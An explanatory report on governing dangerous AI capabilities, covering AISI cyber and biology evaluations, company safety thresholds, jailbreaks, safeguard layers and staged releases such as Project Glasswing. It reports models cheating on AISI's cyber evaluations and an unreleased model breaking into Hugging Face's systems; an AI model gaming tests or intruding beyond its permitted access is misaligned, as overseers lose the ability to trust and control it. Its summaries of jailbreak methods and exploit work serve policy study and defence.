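# Norms for governing dangerous AI capabilities that are already widely deployed

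## Which AI capabilities are both dangerous and widely available?

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that can be used for both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes, such as finding flaws in software or helping with laboratory work on pathogens. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have several such capabilities, and their developers sell access to companies and individuals. Governance therefore often begins after release, when many people already use the capability, most of them for good reasons. Developers and governments have responded with tests to determine whether a capability is dangerous, gradual release, checks on who may use a model, export controls, and proposals borrowed from arms control.

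### One skill, two users

Software flaws show most clearly why useful and harmful skills are hard to separate. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 64-character name but never check the length of the name it receives. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one can make the computer run the sender's instructions. To find the flaw, a person or a model has to read the code, notice the missing check and build an input that triggers it. Defenders and attackers both do this work and make the same requests to the model. They differ only in the last step, when a defender adds a line that rejects long names and an attacker sends the input to machines that don't have the fix installed. A flaw unknown to the people who could fix it is called a zero-day, and an attacker who finds one first can use it before a fix exists.

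AI can help defenders find and repair software flaws. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that do this, and the organisers planted 70 flaws in the software for the final. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the seven finalist teams had found 54 of them (77 per cent) by August 2025 and patched 43. In the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found only 37 per cent. The finalists left eleven flaws that they had found but not patched, which an attacker could exploit in a live system. The organisers also announced that four of the systems were already free for anyone to use, so attackers can download them as easily as defenders can.

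Biology poses a similar problem, though the work is slower and needs a laboratory. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release of December 2025, reported that AI systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Advice on why a culture failed to grow can help both a student and someone trying to produce a pathogen. High scores on a knowledge test are weak evidence of danger, since much of that knowledge is in textbooks. The laboratory finding is more worrying, though a successful experiment is still some way from a usable weapon.

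Both findings come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time the report was published.

### Four degrees of availability

The danger also depends on who has access to the capability. Availability has roughly four degrees, which differ most in what the developer can still withdraw.

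When a developer keeps a model inside the company, only staff use it, although outside evaluators may get temporary access. For example, AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, shortly before its launch, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. At this stage the developer can withdraw the capability completely by switching the model off, unless someone has stolen the trained parameters.

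**Open to vetted users.** The developer gives access only to people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic, another American developer, restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026. The developer can close an account, shrink the group or replace the model, but it cannot recall what users have already produced, such as a list of flaws or a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

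A model that is **public with safeguards** is open to anyone who signs up, but it runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten filters, ban users and retire the model. Bans work less well than they do among vetted users, because a stranger can return under another name. Retiring a model is also expensive once other firms have built products on it.

**Open-weight models** are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once the parameters are released, the developer permanently loses the means to control access, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Deleting the file from the developer's own site does not stop existing copies from working. AISI also lists benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model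 to a particular task and rely on a base that no supplier can change or discontinue. This last benefit exists because the developer cannot withdraw the model.

A model can fall under two of these degrees at once, for instance when a developer sells it to the public with filters on cyber requests but relaxes those filters for vetted security teams. Capabilities also tend to become more widely available over time. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

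### Safeguards, uplift and norms

Safeguards are the measures around a model that block or detect misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of getting help that the safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks take no skill. For example, when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers tried again a few times. Universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules, have become harder to find. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, although every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. In February 2026, however, AISI described an automated technique that generates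 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time experts need to find a jailbreak may be a poor guide to how long a safeguard will hold.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. One way to measure it is to give a task to two similar groups, let only one use the model, and compare how many in each group finish. The result can differ a lot from what the model achieves alone. For example, a model that fails at the whole task may still get a novice past the one step that would have stopped them. An expert may gain little even from a model that knows a great deal.

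Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools make possible. If thousands of people have downloaded a model that can write a certain exploit, a second model with the same ability adds little. Measuring marginal risk avoids blaming a new model for dangers that already existed. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small additions could raise the total risk considerably without any single release looking reckless.

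A norm is a shared expectation about how one ought to behave. People follow it because peers, customers or governments would hold a breach against them, whereas a public authority makes a law and courts can enforce it. Testing by AISI is a good example, since AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, which depends on the companies' consent. The thresholds at which developers promise stronger protections also began as company policy. Norms can become law, and some measures, such as export controls, are law from the start.

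### Measuring the ability to attack a network

Researchers have measured AI cyber capabilities, and AISI has published some of the most detailed results. Without such measurements, the danger would be only a guess and would not justify much restraint.

The simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion requires chaining dozens of steps across many machines.

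AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model works without human help and can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI records how many steps it completes.

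In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes that test as a simulated industrial control system.

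Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, so these results are too few to show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was the better attacker in April. The change from no completions by any model to repeated completions by two is much firmer evidence that models have improved. The higher May figure for Mythos Preview came from a new version of the same model, so a rule that requires testing only when a product gets a new name could miss such a change.

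By July, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved it in 1 of 10 attempts, shortly before the planned publication of its weights. It reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5.

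A completion is limited evidence of attack capability because the network contains an intentional attack path and has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. In July 2026, AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a count of successes is more reliable when someone has checked how the model achieved them.

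AISI also tracks how quickly models are improving, using a separate set of tasks and estimates of how long each would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

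A later, harder test resolved some of these doubts. AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated research company, with the American security firm SpecterOps. The goal is to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research domain. The simulation has endpoint protection, signed or encrypted internal traffic and no planted route to the goal. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Diario TI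 reported that AISI had expected no public model to solve the range in 2026.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. A router error let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. One Windows protection was off, and no security team was watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or a human guide might well improve the results. The lack of defenders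 makes it hard to say how a real company would fare, but it does much less to explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Persuasion

Developers do not restrict every capability that researchers measure. AISI has also studied how well conversational AI persuades people, in large-scale experiments published in *Science* in December 2025.

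Persuasion is dual-use: it can help a health service encourage vaccination or help a swindler empty a pensioner's savings account. Developers sell it with almost no access limits, as part of the ordinary writing and conversation that a general chatbot offers. One likely reason is that filters can rarely detect misuse from the text alone. A request for a working exploit at least looks unusual, whereas a fraudulent appeal for donations may be word for word the same as an honest one and differ only in whether the charity exists.

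## Who decides that a capability is dangerous, and by what test?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which capabilities are dangerous. A developer publishes a safety framework that lists the dangers it watches for and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it promises stronger protections. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common subjects.

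### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause severe harm with a model's help and how they would do it. In one biological threat model, a person with basic scientific training uses a chatbot to make a known pathogen. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It closely tracks a capability only if there is a plausible route to such a harm and tests can measure the capability. The harm must also be immediate or beyond repair, and people must not have been able to cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

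The company then sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", making a familiar kind of attack more likely or more frequent. It reaches "Critical" if its capabilities could create "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent".

Next, staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, giving it the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The biology tests follow five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate danger, and it can add slower studies, such as expert probing or laboratory experiments. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores and other evidence to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI treats the scores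 as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since better tools may later draw more out of it.

Finally, OpenAI staff list the ways a user could cause the harm, match each one to a safeguard and measure how well the safeguard works. They may argue that the model refuses to help even when someone tries to jailbreak it, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

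### The thresholds for biology

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | What the company promises |
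|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic technical background | The help "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can run the equipment itself | "A highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the full production of a biological threat "without human intervention" | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
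| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Protections at least as strong as the present ones |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits novel weapons | Equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |

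The two companies' lower thresholds are nearly the same, since both describe a novice and a known weapon. Their upper thresholds differ more, especially in the response they require. OpenAI promises to stop development, whereas Anthropic promises to extend its protections. Anthropic also describes its upper threshold, CB-2, in more detail. It involves a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, a model that would replace one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists, and a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more.

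OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic assesses CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these dates are fixed, the baseline doesn't rise with each release.

### Why a model over the threshold can still be on sale

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology and released it with extra safeguards. OpenAI called this classification a precaution because it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy access to, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

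The companies' reasoning is that a dangerous capability does little harm if dangerous users cannot reach it. Anthropic protects models at CB-1 with a set of measures that it calls ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) still publishes the outline that it drew up in 2024, which has four layers:

- Access controls give most customers the standard filters and relax them only for partners whose trustworthiness and purpose Anthropic has checked.
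- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read each request and score the answer as the main model writes it, so they can stop an answer partway through.
- Slower monitoring looks for misuse that the live filters missed. A cheap model can scan large amounts of text and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Staff look for new jailbreaks, partly by paying outsiders to report them, and update the classifiers.

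Anthropic also guards the trained parameters against theft, since a thief could run the model without any filters. But it is more concerned about a universal jailbreak, because that could give many people an unguarded model at once.

Anthropic thinks a developer at CB-1 should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". It expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. AISI's results support that caution, since its testers bypassed every system they tried. But a novice making a pathogen would need help many times over weeks or months, and each request would give monitors another chance to catch them. A jailbreak that takes an expert several hours is of little use to a novice unless somebody shares it.

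This defence is weaker for CB-2, where the attacker has money and trained staff. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect CB-2 models with safeguards that even a well-resourced group could not reliably jailbreak, and with security close to the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. Whether a model has reached CB-2 therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence is thin. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's CB-2 assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since May 2026.

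### What a laboratory trial found

The most direct way to check a threshold such as CB-1 is to measure uplift in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues did this in a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. The groups were about equal in size, so these percentages represent four people and five people respectively.

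The researchers also pooled results from the separate tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that AI help made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, because nearly everyone in both groups failed. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no uplift. So few people finished that even a doubling of the completion rate could have gone undetected.

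The trial provides even less evidence about later models. A newer model might help novices more, as the British government's findings of December 2025 suggest. The trial also covered only laboratory work, and AI help might matter more or less in obtaining materials and deploying a weapon. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and more participants would be far more informative than another knowledge test, but it would take months, and developers now release models faster than that.

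### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

Companies often treat a model as dangerous before they have shown that it is. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out the level of biological uplift that called for ASL-3 protections, so it applied them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says that OpenAI has likewise treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

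The main argument for this standard is that one of the two possible mistakes could do much more harm than the other. If a company adds filters to a harmless model, the model will wrongly refuse some biologists' requests. If the company waits for proof that a dangerous model is dangerous, the proof could be an epidemic. Tests also tend to miss abilities that users discover later. The Hong trial is an example of what waiting would involve. OpenAI made its decision about ChatGPT agent in the same summer, and the trial's results would have given it no clear reason to add safeguards or to leave them out.

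But under this standard, the label carries less information as models improve, because companies find it harder to rule anything out. A model might be rated High because it has helped novices in an experiment or because the available tests can no longer rule out the danger, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. Anthropic had difficulty ruling out a capability in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research but admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

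Acting on an unproven suspicion also requires a greater sacrifice at a higher threshold. At the lower level, a company can add filters and keep selling the model, but at OpenAI's Critical level, it is supposed to stop development. OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. In its 2025 framework, the company had expected to update its rules before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting them after the announcement.

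"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable basis for safeguards that a company can later relax, particularly in biology, where one mistake could kill many people. It is a weaker basis for permanent restrictions. The standard would work better if companies also said what result would change their minds, such as a large trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it.

### Capabilities with no threshold

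A capability can be harmful even if a developer sets no threshold for it, as OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions had to come from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

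In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing. He noted that the old Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He argued that society might need to respond to such a model, but OpenAI would too. His objection is strong for a model that powerful, but the removal is easier to defend for models already on sale, because a company can monitor for influence campaigns without a threshold. Still, OpenAI's definition is based on deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a manipulated election might not meet it.

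Persuasion has since partly returned as a risk category. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, probably because of the laws the document addresses. The framework sets three tiers each for cyber offence and weapons but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. According to METR, Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation.

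Anthropic's July 2026 policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Yet in April the company had limited Mythos Preview to vetted users. So a company can restrict a capability without a threshold, but outsiders then have no published standard to hold it to. Another gap is that OpenAI's work on nuclear and radiological risks is limited to research, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information.

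### Training compute as a proxy

Governments have often used a simpler measure, training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. President Biden's executive order on AI covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and US export rules have also relied on compute. Officials can estimate training compute before anyone tests the model, and they can count and license the physical chips involved.

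*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute is a poor proxy for danger. First, developers can get more out of the same hardware. Chinese firms trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export controls. Second, small, specialised systems can be dangerous. The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. Another example is a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied warships. A rule based on compute would miss such systems and might burden a large model that has no military use.

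They also think the proxy makes policy unstable. Because officials never defined the misuse they wanted to prevent, they could later relax the limits for commercial reasons without having to show that the danger had passed. Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponisation by what a system can do or what someone intends to do with it, and measuring that with regularly updated tests.

Their examples show that a system trained with little compute can still be dangerous. They are less useful for judging general-purpose models, since most of them concern military targeting, where tasks such as recognising a ship don't require a frontier model. General models have usually gained skills with scale, so a large training run is still a good reason to look closely. Under an earlier version of its policy, for example, Anthropic agreed to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective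 compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. The company then used the test results to decide what protections it needed. Using compute to decide when to test is better than using it to decide whether a model is dangerous, as long as regulators can also order tests of smaller models.

### Who should set the acceptable risk?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies making these decisions at all. They argue that engineers can measure a risk, but that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it is acceptable, because the public bears the harm. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who thought that an expert's role in a democracy ended with estimating the risk. Starr also suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths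 a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have instead set their own limits and used a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker ones.

Their paper is mainly about military AI, but its criticism also applies to biology. OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not how likely that harm must be to make a release unacceptable. It promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic asks whether harm becomes "significantly" more likely. Two careful reviewers could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether a model meets these standards.

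A company can also change the wording of a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model that can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording is more precise, but a model that helps experts a great deal without replacing a specialist might meet only the old description.

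In its policy, Anthropic concedes much of this criticism, writing that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Until such a system exists, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. The company publishes a report on its risks every three to six months and is working towards regular outside review, but it requires that review only in limited cases. Under OpenAI's policy, the company may ask outside experts for advice, but its leadership decides.

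The companies can fairly say that somebody has to decide now and that they know their models best. This justifies using company thresholds temporarily, but the people who judge the risk still have a conflict of interest because they also profit from the release.

Legislators have started to take over part of the decision. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, although they still choose their own thresholds. The EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's framework for these rules covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in its own Preparedness Framework. The law has widened the range of harms OpenAI must consider, but OpenAI still decides how much risk is acceptable.

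### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic made a stronger promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If the protections were not ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors did.

The February rewrite dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that one company's pause might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

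The company still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when all its leading competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched their protections. Both promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would trigger neither. In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in the current text it says it would strongly consider doing so in other cases.

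Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a related exception that lets it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's argument is most convincing when competitors already sell the same capability, because a pause would then keep it from few people. It is less convincing when a company is ahead, and the new policy contains no commitment on biology for that case. The change also makes the promise harder to enforce. Under the old policy, anyone could have called it a breach if Anthropic trained a model without adequate protections. Now critics would also need to know how close its competitors are and how good their safeguards are, and much of that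 information is secret.

Companies sometimes hold back a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described how the company had paused internal training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had tightened those standards after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

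## What does staged release achieve?

A developer that is worried about a model can release it in stages, to successively larger groups. The early users can find problems or prepare defences before anyone else has access. How much this achieves depends on how long the developer can keep the model within a small group, and on what that group does in the meantime.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI drew wide attention to staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generates text. The company described the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. During those months, it let some outside researchers study the larger versions.

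OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It also called the delayed release an experiment, because it thought AI researchers would eventually need shared rules about what to publish. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version.

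Many AI researchers criticised OpenAI's decision to delay the release. They said OpenAI was stirring up fear of a danger outsiders could not check, and that the delay mainly hurt academics who could not afford to train their own model. The delay was also easy to get round. In August 2019 two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

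The lack of misuse is weak evidence that staging worked. The more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was too weak to help scammers much, because OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse after Gokaslan and Cohen released their copy. Defenders also could do little during those nine months except build software to detect machine-written text.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Defenders can do more about software flaws, because someone who learns of a flaw can fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic tried using staged release to address such flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. Soon afterwards, AISI found that this model was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network.

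*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. A second copy of the model then judged whether the report was real and worth attention. The team says this simple method found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

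The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD compares the numbers on network packets by subtracting one from another. An attacker could choose a number so far out of range that the subtraction gave a wrong result, making the system treat the number as both too low and too high. The system would then delete the only entry in a list and try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, which crashed the machine. The thousand runs that uncovered this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000 in total.

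Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws than its ability to find them. In an experiment on Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced only two in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers were most concerned by the model's ability to combine separate exploits into a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This suggests that the model could greatly increase what novices can do, but the evidence is a company's anecdote about its own engineers, who are not typical novices.

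The model's skill at attacking software came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training by Anthropic. Any rival that made similar improvements could expect to get the skill too, so Anthropic had reason to think its lead would be temporary.

### Who got access

On 7 April Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

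Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can use them to remove flaws before shipping a program. But they thought attackers might gain more at first, while much old code was still unfixed. They reasoned that a head start would let defenders begin fixing the most important systems before similar models became common.

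The restriction failed on the day of the announcement, when a few members of a private chat group got into the model, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's habits. The Next Web adds that they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

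The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred from the ease of this leak that China must already have gained access, but he offered no other evidence. The episode shows that a developer can't assume attackers have no access during the early stage, even when the trained parameters stay secure.

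### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic extended Project Glasswing on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview but with stricter safeguards. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It kept a version without the cyber safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company was selling a public version less than three months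 after saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic supported the change with test results. Outside testers it had invited to attack the classifiers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. But on 2 June the company had written that it had not yet built the necessary safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. Outsiders cannot tell whether it finished its testing in the following week or changed its standard for sufficient safeguards once the product was ready.

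Anthropic had made the public release depend on better safeguards, and it set no target for how many flaws defenders should fix first. Glasswing therefore gave defenders a head start, and it also gave Anthropic nine weeks to build filters while it learned from a small group of users. Anthropic could finish the filters itself, but the repairs depended on thousands of other people.

### How a flaw gets reported and fixed

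Glasswing borrowed the software industry's custom of coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw privately tells the software's maintainers and gives them time to fix it, usually 90 days, before publishing the details. If they release a patch sooner, the finder waits about 45 more days so that users can install it. Without a deadline, maintainers could keep a flaw secret forever and would have less reason to fix it.

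Anthropic follows this custom for the open-source flaws its models find. An outside security firm first reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the raw findings instead, which Anthropic sends without an independent check. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it shortens the timetable to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. It also publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details that does not reveal them. Anyone can later use the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered the finding.

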